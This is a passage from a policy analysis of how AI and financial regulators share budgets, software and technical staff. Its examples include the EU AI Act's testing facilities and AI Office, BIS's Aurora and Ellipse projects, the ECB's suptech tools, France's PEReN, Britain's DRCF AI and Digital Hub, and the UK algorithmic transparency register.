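The total is almost 150 times the pilot's budget, but this ratio exaggerates the difference in effort. The €220 million pays for several years of operation at large sites and includes money from member states, whereas the pilot was a preparatory project paid for entirely by the EU. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) splits the cost of a newer round of grants, which will let these facilities test generative AI, equally between the EU and member states. If the original projects had the same split, the EU's share would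 be about €110 million, or 73 times the pilot's budget. Neither figure includes national authorities' own budgets.

The work programme sets aside €87.3 million for putting AI to use, including the generative AI tests, AI in public administration and health care, and test sites for virtual worlds. Enforcing the AI Act is also among its objectives, so these items do not cover everything the EU will spend on oversight.

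The dates are better evidence of priorities than the sums. Developers were due to have working facilities in January 2024, a month before the Commission asked anyone to plan an equivalent for overseers. This order can be defended, since no investigation is needed when a company finds a fault before launch. But it also means that a vendor can present results from a well-equipped test site in a dispute, while the authority has only its own staff to check them.

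Overseers might use the developers' facilities. The Commission says these can support supervised tests in cooperation with national authorities, and a farm with sensors and robots is just as useful to an inspector as to a manufacturer. But a site that had helped a company improve a product would not be independent if an authority later asked it to test that product, because it would be checking its own advice. The authority could avoid this by renting the equipment and bringing its own engineers, though it may not have any.

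### More supervision for the AI Office

The Omnibus also changed who supervises what. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Among systems built on a group's own model, the main exceptions are:

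- products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices
- systems used to run critical infrastructure
- certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

Suppose a large AI company sells a hiring program built on its own model. The small authority can no longer take action against the company, although it still supervises any outside employer that uses the program. If the authority suspects the company of breaking the law, it can send the AI Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and the rules at issue, and gives good reasons for the suspicion. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The authority could still use its paired applications to gather facts for the request.

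This arrangement should prevent 27 authorities from investigating the same company separately. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its systems and explain them, and impose fines. When a high-risk system needs an outside check before sale, the Office must use officially recognised private or public assessors, and the company pays for the check.

The regulation is much less specific about resources and sets no sum or number of posts. The Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Office can recover the cost of its work on a case from a company that has broken the rules, but this money arrives after the investigation, so it cannot pay for engineers in advance.

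The Office can also appoint experts from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and can call on them for help with inspections. This is useful when an authority has a specialist with time to spare. But if ten authorities had two engineers each and the Office borrowed one from each, every authority would lose half its technical staff.

Some of those authorities were late to start work. Nearly a year after the August 2025 deadline for naming them, legislators gave the delay in setting them up as another reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Moving supervision to Brussels may help where a country has no working authority, but not with products that remain under that country's supervision, including the hiring program in the first example.

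### Shared tools for regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. It is unrelated to Inspect's test sandboxes. Under the Omnibus, every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than previously required. Member states can run one together, and the Commission may provide technical support and tools. The AI Office may open its own for the systems it supervises.

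Shared tools would save each authority from writing its own application forms, test plans and reports. The €2 million grant in the 2024 call was meant to produce common versions, ideally within ten months, and to have authorities and companies try them within 16 months. It set targets of 27 participating countries, at least 60 AI providers, and at least 40% start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. These targets measure participation, but not whether the tests find faults or officials get better at finding them.

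EUSAiR, a project that the AI Office supports, ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026 in which providers and regulators could test real products against the Act, according to the European Commission. ALLAI, one of the partners, says in *EUSAiR* that it is responsible for a common framework to guide national authorities in setting up and running their sandboxes.

For the hiring program, a shared tool could generate paired applications in each country's language, run them through the program and put the results in a standard report. The vendor could later show this report to authorities elsewhere, who would know how to read it. An official would still have to decide whether the remaining gap between men and women was lawful and whether the vendor had followed the agreed plan in good faith. If the vendor had, the AI Act would protect it from fines.

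Shared tools cannot extend that protection to other laws. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) reports that companies fear penalties under rules such as the Medical Device Regulation even if they take part in a sandbox, and that a lack of success stories makes them hesitate. Firms that expect to pass have the least to fear, so they may be the most likely to volunteer. Authorities would then practise mostly on safer products, and would need their investigative powers and a laboratory to examine the others.

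## Trials of shared supervisory technology in finance

Financial supervisors in many countries already share software, while the EU's shared laboratory for AI is still being planned. This supervisory technology, or suptech, collects reports from banks and insurers and checks them for errors and signs of trouble. If a bank reports ten times as many loans as in the previous month, one program can flag a likely extra zero. Another can show that several banks have lent heavily to the same property company.

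Supervisors have practical reasons to build some of their technology together. Banks in different countries report similar figures on loans, losses and capital, so a program written for one authority may need few changes to work for another. Engineers are also scarce. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a partnership that promotes access to finance in poorer countries, cites a survey in which nearly 90% of central banks said recruitment had become harder over five years. Finally, banks and criminals operate across borders, and a pattern that looks harmless in one country's records may look suspicious when compared with another's.

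### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, builds prototypes for them through its Innovation Hub. One prototype, described in BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), is the closest thing in finance to a controlled experiment on pooling data. It simulated payments between banks and measured how much better a program could detect money laundering when it had data on more of those payments.

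Real payment records are sensitive and hard to obtain, so the team generated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team added two kinds of money laundering to this data. In layering, money from one account spreads through layers of accounts at different banks and recombines at the end. In smurfing, launderers split the money into payments too small to trigger a report. A bank in the middle of either scheme may see only a modest sum arrive and leave.

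The team tested a set of fixed rules, similar to the ones banks commonly use, and four machine-learning models. They ran each method on data from a single bank, one country or all six countries. With data from all six countries, the best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as the accounts themselves. It found about 80% of the launderers.

No bank could simply hand over its customers' payments, so the team also tried three ways of protecting them:

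- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.
- **Local differential privacy** adds random noise to each record before it leaves the bank.
- **Federated learning** leaves the data where they are. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

Encrypting everything proved impractical even for this small dataset, on computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore encrypted only the details that identify people and added noise to the rest. But noise can hide the payments just below a reporting threshold that an investigator would look for. If the threshold is €10,000, a smurfer's payment of €9,900 might appear in the pool as €10,150.

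| Arrangement | What participants share | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | Nothing | Over 50% | About 40% |
| Federated learning among banks | Changes to the model | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| One pool per country | Protected data within the country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
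| One pool per country, with federated learning across borders | Protected data within the country, and changes to the model | 70% | Over 75% |
| One pool for all six countries | Protected data | About 75% | 80% |

BIS emphasises that pooling with privacy protection found up to three times as many launderers and cut false alarms by up to 80%. Both figures compare pooled machine learning with fixed rules at separate banks, so they combine the effects of pooling and better software. If the fixed rules found 250 of 1,000 launderers and raised 1,000 false alarms, machine learning at separate banks would find a little over 500 and raise 600, and the six-country pool would find 750 and raise 200. About half of each improvement therefore came from software that a bank could install on its own.

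The other half is still a large gain. A wider view also shows investigators how the accounts in a scheme are connected, which matters because closing one account may leave the rest of the scheme running. The national pools could not trace a scheme beyond the country's borders.

The evidence for federated learning among banks is less clear, because the report is inconsistent about how many launderers it detected. One passage gives a detection rate slightly below 70%, but the summary says it found twice as many launderers as the fixed rules, or about 50%. If the summary is right, federated learning did no better than each bank's own model, and the table shows no advantage in false alarms either. This matters because federated learning requires the least sharing, which makes it the easiest method for a data protection lawyer to approve.

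None of the three methods guarantees anonymity. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the encrypted data, an attacker could combine noisy records with other information, and changes to a model can reveal something about the data that produced them.

### From synthetic to real payments

Because the data were synthetic, the team knew who was laundering money, which no bank knows about all its real customers. BIS estimates that authorities seize less than 1% of the money that criminals launder. A model trained on real cases would learn mainly from launderers who were caught, who may have been the careless ones. If investigators know about 100 of 1,000 launderers and a model finds 90 of those 100, its measured detection rate is 90%, but nobody knows how many of the other 900 it would find.

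The team also assumed that every bank used the same data format and left no fields blank, that no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and that launderers' habits stayed the same. Real launderers would respond once they learned that supervisors could see across borders, perhaps by waiting a month between payments or using more cash.

A percentage reduction in false alerts doesn't show how many would remain. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 10 million account holders launder money, and fixed rules find 25% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Investigators would get 2,500 correct alerts and 99,900 false ones. With Aurora's best pooled results, they would get 7,500 correct alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so nearly three in four alerts would still be false. Whether they could handle that many depends on the number of investigators and how quickly they can dismiss an alert.

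A later experiment, BIS's *Project Hertha*, found a smaller gain. It tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between many banks, could help them find illicit accounts. The operator's analysis alone found 39% of these accounts, while modelled banks working separately found 44%. Combining the two found 12% more illicit accounts. If that is an increase on the banks' own total, detection rose from 44% to about 49%. Hertha does not refute Aurora, because the two experiments used different data and comparisons, but a budget that assumes detection will triple is probably too optimistic.

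BIS considers trials with real data essential for Aurora's second phase, but recognises that they face legal, data protection and operational obstacles. A South Korean platform has overcome some of these obstacles. According to S&P Global, about 130 financial institutions there use federated learning to train a shared model that detects telephone scams. This suggests that the method can work outside a laboratory, but measuring how much sharing adds would require comparing the shared model with each institution's own.

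### Project Ellipse after the prototype

In Project Ellipse, BIS and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, built a platform for supervisors' own use that combines banks' official reports with news. According to BIS's *Ellipse*, the team first developed a common data model for detailed reports. In the second phase, it combined data on large exposures, which are a bank's biggest loans and other commitments to single borrowers or connected groups, with articles about the borrowers.

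Suppose three banks have each lent heavily to one property developer, and newspapers report that the developer has missed a payment. Ellipse can pick out the negative news, link it to the three banks and map their other exposures. A supervisor could then call the banks that day instead of learning of the problem from their next reports. Ellipse could therefore help supervisors respond sooner in an emergency, even if it didn't reduce their working hours.

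Ellipse was the first program on BIS Open Tech, a site where BIS publishes software for others to test and adapt. It runs on a data platform that the Singaporean authority was developing, and BIS's *Ellipse and the Data and Knowledge Platform* invited other authorities to help extend both. BIS's *Project Ellipse* now lists the project as concluded. BIS describes a working prototype but does not name a supervisor that uses Ellipse in its daily work. The Singaporean authority is the most likely user, and it may well have reused parts of the prototype. Even though the software is openly published, other supervisors would have to connect it to their own data and maintain it.

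### The European Central Bank's shared tools

The European Central Bank (ECB) has gone well beyond prototypes. Since 2014 it has supervised banks jointly with national authorities, and teams that combine its staff with theirs oversee the largest banks. The ECB built its suptech in collaboration with these authorities. Finadium's *ECB unveils suptech strategy for SSM digitalization* reports that the ECB has made tools available to all European banking supervisors, along with a platform for sharing code. The consultancy iason describes the main ones:

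| Tool | What supervisors use it for |
|---|---|
| Agora | Searching a single store of banks' supervisory data in ordinary language |
| Athena | Finding and summarising documents |
| Virtual Lab | Building and trying out AI tools together in the cloud |
| Delphi | Spotting early signs of risk in market data and social media |
| Heimdall | Reading applications from people nominated to run banks |
| Medusa | Managing the findings of supervisory work |
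| Navi | Drawing a bank's ownership structure |

Heimdall helps supervisors check that a bank's proposed directors are honest and competent. Supervisors receive thousands of applications, and the forms contain similar questions in every country, so supervisors can share one program that highlights missing answers and possible conflicts of interest. A human supervisor still decides whether each candidate is suitable.

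The rollout shows that supervisors have access to the tools, but not how often they use each one or whether they trust the results. In December 2025 the ECB (2025) wrote that it was using gains from suptech to focus staff on the most important risks. It does not seem to have published a measurement of the hours saved. It could measure them by comparing the time supervisors spent on similar applications before and after Heimdall was introduced, provided it counted the time spent correcting the program's mistakes.

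Individual authorities have reported saving time with supervisory tools. S&P Global writes that CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, developed a tool with the University of Trento to find misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. The tool cut the analysis of a document from four hours to ten minutes. An unnamed central bank used an AI agent to cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. Each figure covers only one authority and excludes the cost of building the tool.

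The main benefit of sharing CONSOB's tool would be to spread the work of building it. Suppose that work took 2,000 hours. An authority that analyses 100 documents a year would save about 383 hours annually, so it would need more than five years to recover the time. Ten similar authorities sharing the tool would together recover it in about six months, or longer if they had to adapt the tool to other languages or check its conclusions by hand.

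Evidence that suptech changes what firms do is rarer. CGAP describes a 2025 study by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, which examined suptech at the Central Bank of Brazil. The tool revealed inconsistencies in how banks reported risk. The banks then lent less to weaker businesses, although the supervisor had not told them to, and those businesses suffered. Counting the faults the tool found would miss this harm. Only one authority used the tool, so the result supports better tools more than it supports pooling them.

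### Rich and poor authorities

The most widely used figures on suptech come from the Cambridge SupTech Lab's yearly surveys. The latest, the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, covered 148 supervisory authorities, according to S&P Global. CGAP reports that 120 of them were in emerging and developing economies, which leaves about 28 in advanced economies.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
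|---|---|---|
| Use suptech | 85% | 53% |
| Worry that their budget is inadequate | 36% | 60% |
| Report an unsupportive culture | 32% | 40% |

If the first row refers to the survey's respondents, about 59% of them used suptech. A separate survey, Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, found a similar share, with 21 of 33 institutions using suptech, 20 of them to collect or check data. The highlights of CGAP's brief give 85% and 53% as the shares of authorities using AI-powered suptech, but its main text applies these figures to suptech in general, which is more plausible. S&P Global reports that only 2% of supervisors, or about three of the 148, had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

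The trend is harder to establish. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one suptech tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022. But 197 is more than the number of supervisors surveyed, so the count must include authorities that the Cambridge SupTech Lab knew about from elsewhere. The Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) also used a narrower definition of suptech, so the Lab's surveys are difficult to compare. Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025) reports that the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed from 25 percentage points in 2023 to 14 in 2024, but the 2025 figures imply a gap of 32 points. Authorities in poorer countries are unlikely to have fallen so far behind in a year. Only about 28 respondents were from rich countries, so each one changes that group's percentage by more than 3 points.

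The difference in obstacles is more credible because it fits the resources these authorities have. About 40% of those in poorer countries reported too little IT capacity, and a similar share reported too few people who could analyse data. More than 60% named data protection, privacy and security among the main barriers to using AI. A World Bank survey of 27 authorities in such countries, which CGAP also cites, found that none of the African ones used AI in their core supervisory work.

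Some of these countries have pooled resources successfully with simpler software. Twenty-one central banks in Africa and Asia share a program called the Banking Supervision Application and plan to add AI to it. The program has attracted less attention than Aurora, but it is probably the more useful model for a small central bank because it began with the routine work that every member had to do.

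### Why prototypes stall

Many tools never become part of a supervisor's routine. S&P Global cites a catalogue of 390 suptech tools, 304 of which involve AI. Authorities had deployed 61% of the AI tools and 76% of the others, and the rest were prototypes or earlier-stage experiments. Some of those may be only a few months old, so the figures do not show how many tools have failed. The catalogue belongs to Digital Transformation Solutions, a company that helped produce both the Cambridge survey and S&P Global's article.

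Buying software is one obstacle. In the 2025 survey, 39% of all authorities and 34% of those in poorer countries called procurement a major problem. If every authority answered the question, about six in ten in rich countries must have said the same. Poorer authorities may run out of money before they get as far as procurement. In Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The State of Suptech Report 2022*, vendors and authorities gave very different accounts of procurement, and vendors urged authorities to update their procedures. Free software such as Ellipse has no licence fee, but a supervisor still needs somewhere to run it, and 35% of the authorities in the World Bank's survey faced legal barriers to using cloud services. The ECB's Virtual Lab gives national supervisors a common place to build and test a tool before anyone commits to it.

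Differences in how authorities define data cause trouble when a tool moves to a second country. One authority might count a guarantee as part of a bank's exposure to a borrower while another counts only the loan, so the same program would give different warnings for two banks with identical risks. Aurora's designers set this problem aside by assuming common definitions. The ECB has put supervisory data in one store, and the software company Regnology says several European financial authorities are building on a common standard for describing the data that firms report.

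Confidentiality rules can stop a project even when the technology works. A supervisor may have no legal right to send a bank's records to another country, even in encrypted form. Aurora's privacy methods reduce what participants must reveal, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the protected records count as personal data. The ECB and national authorities can exchange much of what they need because EU law already makes them joint supervisors of the same banks.

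A prototype also needs someone responsible for it after the pilot team leaves. *Making suptech work*, by Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, followed the tools of 112 authorities in 97 countries from first experiment to prototype to full use. A dedicated suptech unit was the factor most strongly linked to getting from experiment to full use. Some of the causation may run the other way, since an authority with several successful tools has more reason to create a unit. Still, a unit gives officials somebody to call when a tool breaks. The BIS ended its work on Ellipse when the project was complete, whereas the ECB maintains its tools as part of its permanent supervisory work.

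A shared tool in full use can create new risks. An error in Agora could mislead supervisors in every country that relied on it. CGAP also warns that supervisors and the firms they oversee may depend on the same few technology vendors, so one outage or cyberattack could affect both.

### What AI overseers would need

Banks must regularly send supervisors detailed figures in a set format. The AI Act lets an authority demand a hiring vendor's documents and data, but it does not require vendors or employers to submit regular shortlisting figures that a common program could compare. Without such figures, a shared tool would have little to analyse until an official opened a case.

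Regular reports could reveal faults that no single employer would notice. Suppose 200 employers use the same hiring program, and each receives 10 applications a year from men and 10 from equally qualified women. If the program shortlists 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a typical employer would shortlist five men and four women and have no reason to suspect a fault. Across all 200 employers, the program would shortlist 1,000 men and 800 women, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Legislators would first have to require employers to report the figures, and authorities would have to agree on what counts as an application, a shortlist and an equally qualified applicant.

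The ECB can also fund years of maintenance because banks pay annual fees for its supervision. National supervisors have worked with it since 2014 and share legal duties towards the same banks. AI overseers have run joint tests for a few years and mostly depend on government budgets, and some still have no legal right to see the systems they examine. They could copy the ECB's software much faster than they could establish similar funding, working relationships and legal powers.

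In the 2025 survey, 54% of financial supervisors said they lacked the ability to assess AI tools and models, which is a different task from using AI to read banks' reports. BIS has started Project Noor to give supervisors methods for examining the models banks use. BIS could test Noor by giving several supervisors a lending model with a known fault, letting only some of them use Noor, and counting how many in each group find the fault.

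## Technical teams that serve several regulators

A supervisor can make little use of a method for examining a bank's lending model without staff to apply it, so some governments share specialists as well as software. In France, a central team of data scientists called PEReN works for ministries and regulators. The UK and four other countries have forums in which regulators cooperate as equals, and the British forum has tried out a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. The European Commission has its own specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT).

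| | PEReN | AI and Digital Hub | ECAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Tools, studies and advice on online platforms | Informal advice to companies | Technical support for enforcing EU platform law |
| Clients | French ministries and independent regulators | Companies with questions for at least two regulators | The Commission |
| Specialists | Data scientists and developers | Policy and legal staff | Data scientists and other researchers |
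| How work starts | Yearly talks with each client | A company applies | The Commission assigns it |
| Who sets priorities | PEReN, with the approval of three ministers | A board with a director from each regulator | The Commission |

### A central team in France

PEReN stands for Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique, or centre of expertise for digital regulation. It began in 2020, and in late 2021 legislators allowed independent regulators, not only ministries, to use it, according to PEReN's report for 2022. The team had about 20 data scientists with doctorates or engineering degrees, according to a French Ministry of Culture notice about PEReN's work in 2021.

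PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* lists about 70 projects in 2023, three times as many as in 2021. A team of 20 dividing its time equally among 70 projects would spend about 3.4 staff-months on each. This is only a rough guide to what a client receives, because the team had grown beyond 20 by 2023 and projects ranged from short notes to complete programs.

Each year PEReN asks every client what it needs, then brings the clients together to explain why some projects have to wait. It weighs the work involved against the value to the client, checks that the client can legally use the result, and favours tools that others could reuse. The ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs approve the final programme. An annual programme suits regulators that can predict their needs a year ahead better than those that have to respond to unexpected complaints, although PEReN keeps some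 capacity for urgent work.

PEReN has no budget line of its own. Government start-up funds helped launch it, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise now pays its salaries and running costs. The Directorate is also a client. In 2023, for example, PEReN helped it study how prominently online marketplaces display French and European sellers. If money became tight, the Directorate would have more influence than the other clients over what to cut.

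The ministers' role could also worry a regulator that is investigating a company the government supports. British regulators raised a similar concern about independence in the interviews that led to the Turing Institute's hub proposal. France's May 2024 law on digital regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring PEReN to work independently when it helps Arcom, the media regulator, coordinate the supervision of online platforms.

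### From a request to an electoral roll

One of PEReN's smaller clients is ARPE, which oversees relations between ride-hailing and delivery platforms and the people who work through them. ARPE has to know which companies the law covers before it can hold elections for the workers' representatives. These companies open and close quickly, and they register under so many activity codes that official business data do not reliably identify them.

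PEReN built a program for ARPE that works in three steps:

1. It collects public information about mobile apps.
2. It uses AI and rules based on knowledge of the sector to pick out likely platforms and discard most of the others.
3. It gives ARPE's lawyers references to read, and they decide whether the law covers each company.

ARPE used the program while preparing the electoral rolls for the May 2024 elections. This is the most direct link between PEReN's 2023 work and an official decision, because workers on an overlooked platform could have lost their vote. PEReN does not report how many platforms the program found that the lawyers would have missed. If the lawyers already knew of 40 platforms and the program suggested 10 more, three of which the law covered, the program's contribution to the decision would be those three. Any time it saved would be a separate benefit.

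PEReN and CNIL, the data protection authority, helped Arcom write technical requirements for age checks on pornographic websites, which Arcom adopted in its *Référentiel déterminant les exigences techniques minimales applicables aux systèmes de vérification*. Arcom's *Protection of persons under 18 online* (2025) announced formal notices to five such sites. PEReN deserves only limited credit for the notices, because Arcom had found no age checks at all on those sites, which can be established without data science expertise. The requirements would matter more in a dispute over a site with a weak check.

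Some tools have served more than one purpose. In 2022 PEReN made a prototype that measured the size and contrast of buttons, to detect designs that steer users towards a particular choice. CNIL then asked for a version that could examine cookie banners. PEReN adapted the prototype to imitate a user's visit and repeat its measurements across many French websites. Reusing the prototype is the kind of saving that the theory of fixed costs predicts. Only a record of CNIL's later cases could show whether the measurements led it to companies it would otherwise have missed.

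PEReN's work on AI models is less advanced. In 2023 it tried published tests on several commercial language models. It concluded that auditors needed new methods and data for models they could examine only from outside, especially when a model was part of a larger product, as it is in the hiring program.

The law of May 2024 extended PEReN's power to run experiments to cover providers of AI systems, and a draft decree from the French Prime Minister sets out how it may collect public data automatically. The power is unsuitable for catching a dishonest company. PEReN may use the experiments only to inform thinking about regulation, and it has to notify a platform before collecting its data, so a company could change how its system behaves beforehand.

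More recently, PEReN helped Arcep, the telecoms regulator, test generative AI services for a report on how these services affect access to the open internet. Arcep also interviewed about 50 experts for the report, which it published in January 2026 and called an initial diagnosis. The report may shape later rules, but it was not a decision about any company.

### Forums of equals

Britain's regulators for competition, data protection and communications founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined the following April. Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight* compares it with similar forums that began in the Netherlands in 2021, Ireland and Australia in 2022, and Canada in 2023. Their members share information and study common problems, but each regulator keeps its own powers and decides its own cases.

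None of the five forums had regulated anything jointly when Cramer did the research. The comparison relies on public documents, so it could miss confidential help with a case. The forums also vary greatly in how much they publish. The DRCF was the most open, while the Irish forum had no website.

Cramer also criticises the forums' weak legal foundations. The Canadian forum works under terms of reference. The one formal agreement Cramer found between its members covered spam and left out the copyright board, which had joined later. Regulators can discuss a company in general terms without such an agreement, but they may need one to exchange evidence about it. Cramer recommends bringing more experts into the forums and suggests that members could lend their international staff to whichever regulator holds the chair.

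France combines a network of regulators with a central technical team, PEReN. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a think tank, explains that France chose a network over a single digital agency partly because the existing regulators were already specialised. The network includes ARPE alongside much larger bodies and can ask PEReN to analyse technical questions.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The DRCF's main experiment in providing a joint service ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The AI and Digital Hub gave free, informal advice to companies whose products raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. It advised the companies on the rules but did not test their systems. DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives unusually complete figures:

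| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial assistance | 11 |
| Time to answer accepted applications | 93 to 169 days, against a target of eight weeks |
| Set-up cost | £256,009 |
| Staff cost during the pilot | £803,498 |
| Marketing, evaluation and other costs | £209,741 |
| Total cost | £1,269,248 |

The total comes to about £63,000 for each company that received any help. That figure is high partly because the set-up cost is divided among so few companies, and it doesn't count other companies that could read eight anonymised case studies. But even without the set-up cost, the average was about £51,000. At £100,000 a year for an engineer, the total would have paid for nearly 13 engineers for one year.

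The answers took between 1.7 and 3 times as long as planned. One regulator led the work on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the text, and their procedures and tolerance for legal risk differed. If each regulator independently had an 80% chance of approving a text on time, two would both be on time in 64% of cases, and all four in 41%. The regulators saved some time by sharing early drafts, which revealed disagreements sooner. A board of directors from the four regulators and the DRCF's central team also met every two weeks to settle problems.

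Some of the delay arose because many applicants did not know enough about the rules to ask a precise question, so staff had to help them write one. A small regulator that asks a technical team for help could have the same difficulty. Staff also found that talking to companies directly, through webinars and individual meetings, worked well. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn, but the Hub received only 30 applications in the whole year.

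The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to review the pilot. The reviewers used interviews, documents and feedback from participants. Companies told them that the advice had saved time and money and made them more confident. One company made the UK a priority market after receiving the advice. The reviewers recommended continuing with a modestly larger service, sorting simple questions from complex ones, and adding short joint projects on particular themes.

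These are reasonable measures of a service for companies, but they do not show whether the companies later followed the rules or whether the regulators got better at finding those that broke them. The regulators did report better working relationships and a greater understanding of new technology, and one said the Hub had helped them see themselves "not just as enforcers, but as enablers". Confidence between regulators could help in a later joint investigation. The pilot provides good evidence about the cost of agreeing on common advice but almost none about sharing engineers, because the Hub's staff were policy and legal specialists, who at times lacked even IT support.

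### Specialists inside the enforcer

ECAT opened in April 2023 to help the Commission apply the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. PEReN writes that the Commission chose a model similar to its own. The two teams have similar skills, but ECAT mainly serves one enforcer. Its specialists are therefore closer to the cases, and no group of ministers has to choose between competing requests from regulators.

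National regulators gain less from this arrangement unless ECAT shares its methods. It has done some of this with PEReN, which signed a cooperation agreement with the Commission in 2023 and renewed it in 2024. In February 2024 the two teams helped run a competition in Brussels to write open-source tools for studying platforms' algorithms.

Germany's government proposed a mixture of these designs in 2025, in a draft law to apply the AI Act. The law would place a coordination and competence centre inside the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. The agency would supervise many AI systems itself, and the centre would help other German authorities with difficult technical questions. The agency and the other authorities would then compete for the same specialists. A rule reserving part of the centre's time for the other authorities would protect them better than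 a general duty to cooperate.

Support for hiring technical staff extends well beyond Europe. GRIP's *Regulation agencies across globe issue technologist statement on building digital capacity* reports that 24 agencies signed a joint statement on using more technical expertise in enforcement, after a meeting of technologists from competition and consumer protection authorities. The statement is good evidence that enforcers see a need for technical staff, but signing it did not require an agency to give up a post or share an engineer.

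### Small clients and large ones

PEReN's work does not suggest that large regulators take most of a shared team's time. ARPE appears as a beneficiary four times in PEReN's published list of projects for 2023, as often as the much larger Arcom. Besides the program for finding platforms, PEReN helped ARPE measure how active each platform was, analysed the figures that platforms published about their workers, and designed an introduction to algorithms for the people ARPE deals with. At 3.4 staff-months per project, the four projects would take more than a year of one specialist's time.

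The comparison is imperfect because PEReN leaves some confidential projects off the list, and a large regulator's project could take ten times as long as a small one's. For now, the list supports the claim that a central team can help a small regulator a great deal, but larger clients could still be getting most of the hours. Publishing the staff time spent on each client, even in broad ranges, would show whether they are.

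de Mercey and Ravier (2023), in *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, reviewed French digital regulation for an advisory body of the economy ministry. The ministry is one of the three that oversee PEReN, so the review was only partly an outside one. It found that PEReN had earned a good reputation, and that giving every regulator its own team large enough to work alone would cost too much. A speaker at a parliamentary hearing in 2025 likewise told the Assemblée nationale that PEReN avoided inefficient duplication.

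But de Mercey and Ravier noted that PEReN's legal texts did not guarantee that it would accept a regulator's request. They proposed a right to call on the team for priority subjects, especially the Digital Services Act and an EU law on access to data. This would make PEReN more dependable for the regulators that enforce those laws, but could make it less dependable for ARPE, whose electoral rolls would not count as a priority. As in queueing theory, sharing specialists cannot make up for having too few of them. If PEReN had 240 staff-months a year and priority requests grew from 120 to 200, the time left for other requests would fall from 120 to 40.

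Access to evidence is another obstacle. Interviews by de Mercey and Ravier suggested that regulators might not always be able to share information from their investigations with PEReN. Without this information, a technical team can still build general tools but cannot help decide the case. Under an agreement with PEReN, the Autorité de la concurrence, which enforces competition law, can appoint PEReN staff as external rapporteurs, who examine a case for the authority. Other regulators might copy this arrangement if their laws allow it.

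PEReN now has to turn down or postpone some requests, so researchers could measure its effect on regulators' decisions by comparing projects that narrowly made the yearly programme with similar ones that narrowly missed it. After two years, they could check whether regulators with accepted projects had opened more cases, finished them sooner or lost fewer appeals than those with rejected projects. The study would have to account for regulators that may have hired a contractor after being rejected. PEReN's present figures, such as 15 public code collections and almost 100 outside users of its code platform, measure its activity and don't show whether it affects decisions.

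PEReN's larger clients have kept building their own technical skills, despite fears that they would stop. Umberto Berkani, who leads investigations at the competition authority, told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that the authority, with about 200 staff, has a digital economy unit with its own data scientists. The consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, also uses PEReN and is setting up a data and AI unit, which it expects will help it apply the AI Act. The DGCCRF is likely to become France's coordinating authority for the Act. These teams may duplicate some of PEReN's work, but they also give it colleagues who can ask precise questions and recognise a poor answer.

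Smaller regulators are more likely to become dependent on the shared team. If app stores change the way they publish information, ARPE's program may stop working, and ARPE would probably have to ask PEReN to repair it. PEReN has tried to avoid this problem at the transport regulator by training staff there to maintain the code that collects data from route-planning apps. This works only if the regulator has someone with enough programming experience to be trained.

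## Audits of public algorithm registers

Using a public register takes a small regulator much less work than running a program it has to maintain. Anyone with a browser can look up which automated systems an organization uses, what they are for and who is responsible for them. This saves overseers work only if the systems are listed and the entries are informative, and auditors have found both missing systems and uninformative entries.

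### One entry from the British register

British public bodies describe their systems in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the Open Government Partnership, each entry has two tiers, a short summary and a longer technical part. A typical entry for a consequential system is the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published on 16 December 2025. People who claim Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest requests to an official.

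| Subject | What the department published | What it withheld or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding the requests with the highest risk of fraud before paying them | Nothing obvious |
| Data | Details of the live claim; the model learned from the outcomes of past requests | Which details the model uses, and 8 of the 9 fields about the data behind it |
| Human role | An official decides each referred request, without knowing that the model sent it | How many requests this involves |
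| Supplier | No outside company | Nothing |
| Performance | About three times as effective at finding risky requests as a random sample | The underlying rates |
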